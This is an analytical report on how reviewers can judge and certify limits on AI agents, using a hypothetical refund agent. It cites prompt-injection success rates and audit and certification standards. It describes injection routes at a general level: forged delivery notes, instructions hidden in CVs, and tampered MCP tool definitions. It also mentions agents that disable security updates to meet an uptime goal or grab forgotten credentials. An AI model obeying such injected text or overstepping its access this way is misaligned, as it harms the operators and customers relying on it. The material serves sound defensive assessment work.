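Other limits are harder to convert. The retailer's agent needs permission to write to customers, and the same permission covers an apology, a promise of next-day delivery and an admission of legal liability. The retailer could confine the agent to fixed templates or have a person read every message, but either would remove much of the reason for using an agent. The joint guidance gives the example of an agent that maximises a system's uptime by disabling security updates, because updates require reboots. The operator could set a maximum delay for updates, but only if someone had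 anticipated that shortcut, and the agent may find others. For limits like these, operators may have to rely mainly on instructions and reviewing models.

### Measured rates of successful injection

How much credit these measures deserve depends on how often they fail. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the test report published with the model, gives failure rates for three settings, with and without added safeguards. In the table, "probes" inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. All figures are for the model with extended thinking, where it writes out its reasoning before acting.

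| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser use | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

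The two right-hand columns can give very different impressions of the same test. Fewer than 1% of coding attacks succeeded, but attackers got through in a third of the scenarios. The second figure is closer to what a reviewer needs if an attacker can keep trying.

The browser results are the best evidence here for crediting filters. Without added safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older Opus 4.8, and in 81 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, they succeeded in 0.08% of attempts and in one scenario. The older model with filters did better than the newer model without them. Probes alone achieved less in the coding test. They barely changed the share of successful attacks on Mythos 5, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios with the probes on, compared with 8 with them off.

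The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is stronger than a result of 0 successful attacks in 129 scenarios can support. If the scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The Decoder also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Comparisons between developers are less certain. Anthropic's card also reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results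 similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models in its agent tests, so resistance to injection does not guarantee good behaviour towards a malicious user.

The newest independent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it funds the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither article specifies which safeguards were running. Still, the differences are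 so wide that it is a mistake for a reviewer to give every model the same credit for its training.

How often attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. The retailer's agent doesn't write code or operate a screen, so a reviewer can learn little about refunds from either result.

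A low rate may also mean only that the attacks were old. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes a US government experiment on agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, using some of the test tasks and reserving others. On the reserved tasks, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. The developer has replaced that model several times since, so the 81% is out of date, but the same caution applies to the coding figures in the table above. Anthropic's automated attacker had trained against earlier models, and one trained directly against Opus 5 might have done better.

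### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Attacks add up in the same way as the retailer's one-in-a-thousand failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is why PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. In the retailer's case, an attempt might cost the attacker only the price of an order that he can later return.

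Real attempts are rarely independent, and published success rates are often lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 found a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Similarly, in the Opus 5 coding results, the formula predicts at least one success in about two-thirds of the scenarios at 0.56% per attempt, but attackers succeeded in only a third.

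The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one of a hundred scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% however often the attacker tries, because repetition achieves nothing in the 99 safe scenarios and isn't needed in the other. A company whose agent is the weak one would still be compromised by every attack, despite the low average.

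The risk can also be higher than the formula predicts when attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. With *p* fixed at 11%, the formula could not have predicted the jump to 81% in CAISI's experiment, because the attackers had raised *p*. The deployer can reduce the risk by limiting how many attempts anyone gets, for example by suspending an account after several blocked requests. Anthropic points out that its testers get many attempts and can tune their attacks to the exact test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the deployment and risk detection each time they try.

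The same question arises when a supplier multiplies the failure rates of its layers. If an input filter and an output classifier each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% only if the attacks that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the classifier. If the same attacks fool both, the combined rate is still 10%. Anthropic argues that its two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That is a good reason to expect less overlap, but it doesn't measure the overlap. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, reports that layered protections have failed in tests where attackers targeted each filter in turn. A reviewer should therefore ask for the failure rate of the whole stack and ignore a product of separate rates.

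### How to grant partial credit

A reviewer can give these measures credit by estimating how often a bad action will happen separately from how large it can be. Advisory controls reduce the frequency, and enforced controls cap the size. Blocking classifiers and reviewing models count as advisory here. They run outside the main model and can stop an action, but whether they do depends on another model's judgment.

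Suppose that 100 of the retailer's conversations each month contain an injected instruction, and that 20% of these attacks succeed without filters and 2% succeed with filters. These figures are invented for illustration. The table gives the expected monthly loss, assuming that each successful attack results in one refund of the largest amount the payment service allows, and that this amount would be $5,000 without the $200 rule.

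| | No filters (20 successes) | Filters (2 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| No enforced limit | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $200 limit in the payment service | $4,000 | $400 |

The filters cut the expected loss by nine-tenths in both rows, which makes them worth paying for. But a retailer with filters and no limit expects to lose more than one with a limit and no filters. The first retailer also has no protection if an attacker finds a way past the filters and the success rate returns to 20%. In the bottom row, the same failure costs the retailer an extra $3,600 a month.

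The reviewer should ignore the filters and the system prompt when calculating the largest possible loss. They deserve credit in the estimate of expected loss only to the extent that the retailer has results for the same model and safeguards, in a setting like its own, with as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. Those results no longer justify credit once the supplier changes the model. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of browser attacks without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.70%, and another change of model could as easily raise it. Some buyers will have little evidence to use, since VentureBeat found in June 2026 that the four large developers it compared publish different kinds of injection results.

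Reviewers also have to make the estimate separately for each kind of harm. In CAISI's experiment, five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. The data-theft task succeeded less often than average, and CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason. A reviewer might accept a 2% chance of a mistaken $200 refund but refuse the same chance of disclosing every customer's address. If the retailer can't find an enforceable way to prevent that disclosure, it can still remove the agent's access to the address field.

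## The case that existing audit standards and law already cover agents

A third group of reviewers concludes that agents need few new tests. An agent signs in with credentials, reads databases and sends requests over a network, so the standards and laws that govern other software should govern it too. When the retailer removes its agent's access to customers' addresses, it is making an ordinary decision about access rights, of a kind auditors were checking long before anyone deployed an agent. These reviewers would ask the retailer for the evidence an auditor already expects from a payment system and check that the audit included the agent.

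### Agents as ordinary IT systems

In joint guidance of 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies advised companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. The agencies are the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two US bodies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", since they run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats as older systems. CISA (2026) listed the use of existing frameworks first among its recommendations when it announced the guidance.

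The agencies divide the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker takes over its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from faults in the set-up, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in a way nobody intended, mislead their operators or follow an attacker's instructions.
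- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, so that one error spreads to the rest.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component or decision caused an outcome.

One scenario supports the case for ordinary auditing particularly well. An insider outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it can write to the whole file system. An auditor could find the fault without knowing anything about language models. The insider had no right to delete logs, but the company let him act through the agent's identity, which had permission to delete them.

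Another scenario is harder for a conventional audit. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity. An auditor who checked only that the company kept logs and that someone read them would probably pass the company.

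The agencies admit that the frameworks are incomplete. They describe the relevant standards as immature and write that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. They also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

The agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks fits poorly with the claim that existing frameworks are enough. If a company could show through an ordinary audit that its agent stays within limits, it would have less reason to keep the agent away from sensitive work. Supporters can reply that deciding where not to use a technology is part of risk management, and that the agencies were applying the usual principles to an immature product. This is a reasonable defence of the frameworks as a way of making decisions, but it doesn't show that passing an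 audit proves much about an agent.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Businesses that buy software as a service often ask the supplier for a SOC 2 report. An independent accounting firm writes it under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its system and lists the controls it relies on, and the accountants give an opinion on whether those controls meet the institute's criteria.

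Three groups of security criteria bear on an agent's limits. The access criteria (CC6) cover whether the company authorises users before giving them credentials, considers least privilege, and removes access that nobody needs any more. The operations criteria (CC7) cover whether it monitors its systems for unusual events and responds to them. The change criterion (CC8) covers whether it authorises, tests and approves changes before they take effect. These criteria apply whether or not the software contains a language model. The refund agent's credential falls under CC6, a sudden run of $199 refunds under CC7, and an edit to the $200 rule under CC8.

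A Type 1 report covers whether controls are designed effectively on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions. If an engineer switches off the $200 rule for a weekend, an auditor preparing a Type 1 report dated the following Tuesday will find the rule in place. A Type 2 auditor could find the gap in the change records if they happen to select that change.

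SOC 2 lets a company choose its own controls. A retailer could list the sentence in its system prompt as its control over large refunds, and the auditor would have to decide whether an instruction to a model is a suitable control. The criteria don't settle that question, so reviewers who reject prompts and reviewers who give them partial credit would still disagree during the audit.

The usual audit methods could also mislead the auditor. Auditors commonly test a rule applied by software once for each type of transaction, because the program will treat the next case the same way unless someone changes it. That reasoning holds for a rule in the payment service but not for the sentence in the prompt.

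Auditors test manual controls by sampling, but a small sample of the agent's refunds would probably miss rare violations. If one refund in a thousand breaks the limit, a random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including a violation (1 − 0.999²⁵). The auditor would need to examine about 3,000 refunds for a 95% chance of finding one.

A company can also leave out of its SOC 2 report the criteria that matter most to a customer. Security is compulsory, but processing integrity, which covers whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, is optional. The retailer could meet every security criterion while its agent refunded hundreds of kettles that never broke. Anyone who cares whether the refunds are correct should check whether the report includes processing integrity.

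### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls for subjects such as event logs, monitoring, intended use and suppliers. The organisation decides which apply and explains why in a document called the statement of applicability. An outside body then audits the management system and issues a certificate.

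The certificate shows that the retailer has a process for deciding what its agent may do, but not that the agent stays within those limits. The retailer's managers might assess the risk of large refunds, decide to address it with an instruction in the system prompt, record their reasons and review the choice a year later. They could plausibly keep the certificate even though one forged delivery note might lead the agent to disregard the instruction.

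The process is still useful to a reviewer because it should establish who owns the agent, what the company intends it to do and who accepted the remaining risk. These facts are often hard to find in a company that has never had to write them down. A buyer should read the certificate's scope and the statement of applicability, since the certification may not cover the part of the business that runs the agent.

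### The federal catalogue applied to a refund

NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue is more specific about access. US federal agencies have to use it, and many private companies borrow from it. Its least-privilege control, AC-6, covers "processes acting on behalf of users" as well as the users themselves. NIST wrote that phrase with conventional programs in mind, but it describes an agent well.

| Control | What it requires | What it would mean for the refund agent |
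|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | The system enforces approved authorisations | The payment service rejects any refund above $200 under the agent's identity; the order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| AC-6, least privilege | Users and their programs get only the access their tasks need | The agent's credential permits order lookups and refunds, with no access to gift cards or customers' addresses |
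| SC-7, boundary protection | The system monitors and controls communications at its boundaries | The agent's execution environment can connect only to the model provider, the order database, the payment service and the chat service |
| AU family, audit and accountability | The organisation decides what to log, reviews the records and protects them from changes | The payment service records every request, including rejected ones, in a log the agent cannot write to, and a named person reviews it |
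| CM-3, configuration change control | The organisation reviews, approves and records changes | Nobody can change the $200 rule, the tools, the system prompt or the model version without a recorded approval |

AC-3 comes closest to settling the argument about prompts, because it requires enforcement. A sentence that the model usually follows hardly fits the description.

CM-3 is easier to satisfy on paper because the organisation decides which kinds of change need review. A retailer that treats its system prompt as ordinary text could rewrite it every day without approval. A provider that hosts the model may also replace the version behind a product name, leaving the retailer with no change of its own to review. If the provider offers fixed versions, the retailer can select one and treat each switch to another as a change.

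How much of the catalogue applies also depends on a judgment companies make before the audit, when they rate a system as low-, moderate- or high-impact and start from the matching baseline. The low baseline includes AC-3 but leaves out AC-6 (least privilege) and CM-3 (formal change control). A retailer that followed the joint guidance and used its agent only for low-risk tasks might rate it low-impact and so start without either control, although the agencies that issued the guidance consider strict adherence to least privilege critical.

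### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, with supplementary guidance, that NIST derives by tailoring a baseline. The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026 to comply with the executive order on terminology.

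NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In early December 2026, it had no draft for either. The newest document on the page was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which is used for tasks such as forecasting equipment failures or ranking job applicants.

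In that outline, NIST (2026) proposes an overview followed by four volumes. The last volume, IR 8605D, covers agents. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but in the January outline it moved the target for the overview and the predictive AI volume to the quarter ending in June 2026. Neither draft was on the project page by December, so NIST appears to have missed both dates. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed, which now looks optimistic for the volume on agents.

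The outline includes a table of eleven sample controls, marking which parts of each the overlay would tailor. All eleven would get new explanatory text and one would get recommended settings, but none would get a different requirement. Under the new text for AC-6, organisations would identify the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". The table supports the view that the existing catalogue can largely cover AI, though the sample concerns predictive models, not agents. NIST also asked reviewers to point out gaps that might need new controls.

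The overlays will be written for organisations that have already implemented the moderate baseline, so a company that skipped least privilege or change control would have to add them. The overlays are voluntary, and a company may adopt as much of the advice as it likes.

NIST has a second project on how agents identify themselves and obtain access. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that early deployments are repeating old mistakes. People share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell from the records who did what. Developers give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them. Other agents run under an employee's account on the employee's computer, with all of that employee's rights.

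Fisher and Galluzzo would correct most of this with standards that already exist. Each agent would have its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials that cover only its task. OAuth 2.0 lets someone delegate limited access to software without handing over a password. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. With these in place, the update agent in the firewall example could present a credential that identified both the agent and the insider, and the file system could refuse to delete logs on the insider's behalf.

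Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that identity does not fully solve the problem of least privilege. An agent with tightly limited access may still find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more. The project's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. The refund agent is an easy case because it has two tools. An agent that investigates security alerts may need to read almost anything, and nobody can list the relevant systems before the alert arrives.

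Booth and colleagues also point out that an agent may combine data from several sources into an answer more sensitive than any of them, which a record-by-record permission check would miss. Someone has to decide whether the user may see that answer, and they leave this question open. They also limit the planned project to agents inside an enterprise and postpone the question of outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a shopping agent that a customer sends to a retailer's website.

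The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has since released a summary of them. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still gave the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and described a demonstration as only one of the possible outcomes. Reviewers can use the underlying standards now, but they don't yet have a NIST guide to combining them for agents.

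CAISI opened a separate consultation on agent security in January 2026 with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents pose novel threats, and that fundamental security principles remain relevant to agents but need adaptation. These answers give only qualified support to the claim that existing standards are sufficient, though the respondents may not represent everyone who deploys agents, and many probably sell products for securing them.

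### OWASP's verification standard

A reviewer who can't wait for NIST can also use OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a catalogue of testable security requirements. OWASP has released version 1.0 and locked its text, and is developing version 1.01. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard recommends the standard to security chiefs as a practical, vendor-neutral way to verify AI systems. He is a consultant at LRQA, which has an interest in assessment work.

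The standard has a chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*. The April 2026 text requires agents to carry out only "authorized, intended, and bounded actions". It lists ways to enforce this, including explicit authorisation, sandboxed execution, cryptographic identity, audit records that reveal tampering, and gates that check an action against its intent and constraints. It also calls for limits on recursion, on how much an agent does at once and on what it costs to run, and requires the agent to halt safely when its behaviour gets out of control.

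These requirements address what a reviewer needs to know about an agent much more closely than a general clause on access rights does. A budget would help the retailer cap its total refunds, but the retailer would have to extend it from running costs to the money the agent pays out. Because the text changes between versions, a buyer who puts AISVS in a contract should cite the version number. Buyers may also come across the similarly named Agent Control Standard, a separate standard that OWASP announced in September 2026.

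### What the law requires, and when

Most of the law that applies to the retailer's agent today does not mention AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that handles personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, including regular testing where appropriate. This duty covers an agent that can read the addresses of customers in the EU, as it does any other software.

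General liability law applies too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case involved a wrong answer and about C$650 in damages, but it shows that a company may gain little in court by blaming its software.

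The EU AI Act sets more specific duties, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. If the retailer used a similar agent to rank warehouse job applicants, two articles would be relevant to the agent's limits, in addition to Article 14 on human oversight.

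Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs can show that an agent exceeded its limits but cannot prevent it.

Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make the model err. A CV with hidden instructions to the model seems to fit that description, though the article does not name prompt injection. The article sets no maximum success rate for such attacks, so a company would have to argue that its protection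 was appropriate, probably with the help of technical standards, and a regulator might disagree.

The Act assigns these requirements mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds a recruitment agent on another developer's model may therefore become the provider of that agent, even though it did not train the model. Companies that think of themselves only as customers of an AI developer could easily overlook this.

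None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a supplier that claims its agent meets Articles 12 and 15 is describing preparation for a future duty. The delay does not affect the GDPR.

Reviewers also need to distinguish laws on deployment from laws on the developers of the most advanced models. Illinois SB 315, for example, concerns audits of frontier developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by whether it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A retailer that rents a model and connects it to a payment service is far below that threshold. An audit of the developer may help the retailer choose a supplier, but it won't establish whether the payment service enforces the $200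 limit or whether anyone reads the logs.

### A clean report that never tested the agent

The usual objection to relying on existing frameworks is that a company can hold a genuine, favourable audit report even though nobody examined the agent. The supplier writes the system description in a SOC 2 report, and may have written it before the agent existed. If the agent went live in the eleventh month of a twelve-month audit period, the auditor had little of its operation to test. The report may also exclude controls at companies the supplier depends on, such as the model provider, and its conclusions may depend on the customer operating certain controls.

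Even an agent within the scope of the audit can go unchecked. Suppose the auditor selects 25 of the retailer's 400 accounts at random and checks that their access is appropriate. The chance that the refund agent's account is among them is about 6%. If the selected accounts are all in order, the report will correctly contain no exception about access. A customer who took that as evidence about the agent would probably be relying on a test that did not include its account.

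Defenders of the frameworks reply that the company can extend the audit's scope. The retailer or its customer can ask that the system description name the agent, and that the auditor examine the agent's account directly and randomly sample only the others. They can add the $200 limit as a separate control, bring the system prompt and model version under change control, and include processing integrity in the audit. The auditor can then examine the configuration, interview the people responsible and test the limit. SOC 2 already allows all of this, though it costs more and requires an auditor who understands where a model's judgment affects the result.

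This reply is partly convincing, because the objection describes a badly scoped audit and auditors know how to correct one. But a supplier with a clean general report has little reason to volunteer for a wider audit, so someone else has to ask for it. Buyers can do so before they sign, when they have the most leverage.

A wider scope also doesn't guarantee that anyone will try to make the agent misbehave. SP 800-53 includes penetration testing (CA-8) only in its high-impact baseline, so a moderate-impact system can meet its baseline without it. NIST has proposed adding CA-8 to the overlay for predictive AI, and may do the same for agents. For now, an agent can go through a properly scoped audit without anyone testing it with a forged delivery note, unless the buyer asks for such a test or for a standard designed for agents, like AIUC-1.

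## The case for certifying agents by adversarial testing

A fourth group of reviewers thinks that documents cannot show how an agent behaves under attack. They would test the retailer's agent with the forged delivery note and hundreds of other attacks, and judge it by which ones succeed. They would repeat the tests every few months, because suppliers replace models, developers add tools and attackers learn.

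These reviewers can largely avoid the dispute over how much credit a system prompt deserves, because they test the prompt, filters, tools and permissions together by attacking the assembled agent. They can also find faults that are easy to miss when reading the design, such as a refund limit that the model can waive through a "manager approved" field. An auditor who checks only that the limit is set to $200 won't discover that a tester with a forged note can get a $900 refund.

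AIUC-1 is the main attempt to base a certificate on adversarial tests. The standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched in July 2025. Its co-founder Rune Kvist likened the standard to SOC 2 in an interview with Fortune (2025). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber supports the standard, arguing that a one-off assessment reveals almost nothing about how an agent will behave six months later. Its writer has joined the consortium behind AIUC-1, and most of the standard's other public supporters sell audits, certificates or certified products.

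### How a certification runs

The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). In February 2026, Schellman became the first audit firm authorised to audit against the standard.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which agents the certificate will cover and which requirements apply to them | The vendor, using AIUC's scoping method |
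| Evidence collection | Gather policies, technical documents and test procedures, and identify what is missing | The vendor and AIUC |
| Remediation | Fill the gaps by changing policies, working practices or software | The vendor, with AIUC's help |
| Technical testing | Run adversarial scenarios against the agent, including prompt injections and attempts at unsafe tool calls | AIUC |
| Audit | Examine the evidence and determine whether it conforms to the standard | An accredited audit firm |
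| Certificate | Review the results of the tests and the audit, then issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Retests | Repeat the technical tests at least every three months | AIUC |
| Renewal | Reassess the agent after a year | The audit firm and AIUC |

The requirements depend on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes text has fewer to meet than one that calls tools.

The audit and the technical tests are separate, so a buyer should find out who did each. BSI, the British standards and certification body, audits a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba describes a more technical audit of production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the test attacks in both cases.

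### Who accredits the auditors

Published accounts differ on who decides which firms may carry out these audits. An online guide, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, names ANAB, the US body that accredits certifiers for many international standards. The documents from the firms involved suggest that AIUC itself decides.

In its announcement of 4 November, Sensiba (2026) calls AIUC "the accrediting body" and says that AIUC gave it provisional accreditation in the summer, then full accreditation after observing its audit of Cresta, a supplier of customer-service agents. The confusion probably arose because several of the audit firms also hold ANAB accreditation for a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman's announcement (2026) mentions ANAB only in connection with that standard, and BSI's three accreditations, from ANAB and its Dutch and British counterparts, are for the same standard.

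The title "accredited AIUC-1 auditor" therefore does not show that an independent accreditation body has checked the firm's AIUC-1 work. When Sensiba announced its provisional status, it listed Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as fellow auditors, but not BSI. Buyers can check a firm's description of its own role against AIUC's list of accredited auditors.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the result as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for agents. The institute's involvement may eventually bring more outside oversight. But Sensiba still named AIUC as the accrediting body two weeks after the announcement, so AIUC seems to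 have kept that role.

### The requirements on an agent's limits

The edition of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in force, in six groups, A to F. AIUC reproduced them in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Most requirements have core controls, worded with "should", and supplemental controls, worded with "may".

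Three requirements bear most directly on whether an agent can exceed its limits.

| Requirement | Core controls | Evidence | Would a system prompt alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B006, unauthorised agent actions | Technical restrictions that confine the agent to its authorised scope; monitoring and alerts | The restrictions on which services the agent can reach, and the monitoring of its actions | No. The core control calls for technical restrictions, such as gateway rules or network segmentation |
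| D003, unsafe tool calls | Authorisation and validation of tool calls; rate limits and transaction caps; logging | Tool configuration, the limits themselves, and records of tool calls | No. A prompt cannot validate a call before it runs, enforce a cap or keep a log |
| D004, third-party testing of tool calls | Tests by outside specialists at least every three months | A report that covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and progress on fixes | No, because the evidence is a test report. An agent limited only by its prompt could still do well in the test |

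D003 leaves the most room for argument. Its opening sentence accepts "safeguards or technical controls", and a vendor might claim that a prompt instruction such as "Never issue a refund of more than $200" is a safeguard. That claim is hard to sustain because the core controls include checking a call's parameters before it runs and enforcing transaction caps, and a prompt instruction does neither. Still, much of the detail appears as examples, so the outcome depends partly on how strictly the auditor reads them.

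AIUC illustrates these requirements with an unauthorised refund. The company has to show how it configured the payment tool, what limits it set and what the tool-call records contain. An outside tester then attempts unauthorised actions, tries to access restricted data and pushes the agent to make decisions outside its scope. The final report gives the acceptance criteria, the findings, any fixes and retests, and the remaining risk. For the retailer, the auditor would see the $200 rule and the tester would try to get past it.

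Combining the two methods addresses a weakness in each. A tester might miss a rare failure in an agent limited only by its prompt, but an auditor applying D003 should notice that no software enforces the cap. An auditor might approve the cap without realising that the agent can issue gift cards, which a tester could discover by asking for compensation in another form.

Elsewhere in the standard, requirement A008, on leaked credentials, lists a system prompt as one way to stop a coding agent from writing passwords and keys into the code it produces. It also calls for detecting credentials in what users type and for storing them securely, so a prompt would count as evidence for only part of the requirement. The strictest reviewers would not accept it even for that part.

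D004 sets no maximum failure rate. It calls for findings and a record of how the company is fixing them, so one certified agent could resist attacks much better than another. The report in AIUC's refund example includes the acceptance criteria, which a buyer needs to see as well as the word "passed".

The choice of attacks also matters. Schellman describes "thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real-world incidents". These are realistic, but attacks that worked on last year's agents may be poor at finding a new agent's weaknesses. In CAISI's hijacking experiment, attacks written for the model worked far better than existing ones. B001, which covers adversarial testing in general, calls for structured red-teaming at least quarterly, in which specialists act as attackers. A buyer should ask how much of that work the testers adapted to the agent and how much they took from a fixed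 library.

### What changed in 2026

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and the 2026 updates better reflect how companies now build agents. One group of changes concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers an agent tools with written descriptions, and some agents can find and connect to new servers while they work.

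The core controls now include restricting tool calls to approved MCP servers (B006 and D003), as well as authenticating callers and encrypting traffic on those connections (B008). E009 requires companies to log third-party connections, and mcp-shield.pages.dev reports that AIUC made it mandatory in the second quarter. Monitoring a tool's definition for changes after approval remains supplemental. This could matter because the model reads the definition, so a server's operator, or someone who had broken into the server, could add an instruction there months after the vendor approved it.

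In the July text, cryptographically verifiable agent identities are only a supplemental control under A003, although the same mcp-shield page presents them as something agents need under the update. Permissions that last for only one subtask are also supplemental, as are measures to stop an agent from silently inheriting the rights of the agent that called it. A company could probably earn the certificate while several agents share one account, as long as it restricts the data they can reach. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board was stricter than its own standard, since it proposed that every agent in scope should have a unique, attributable identity.

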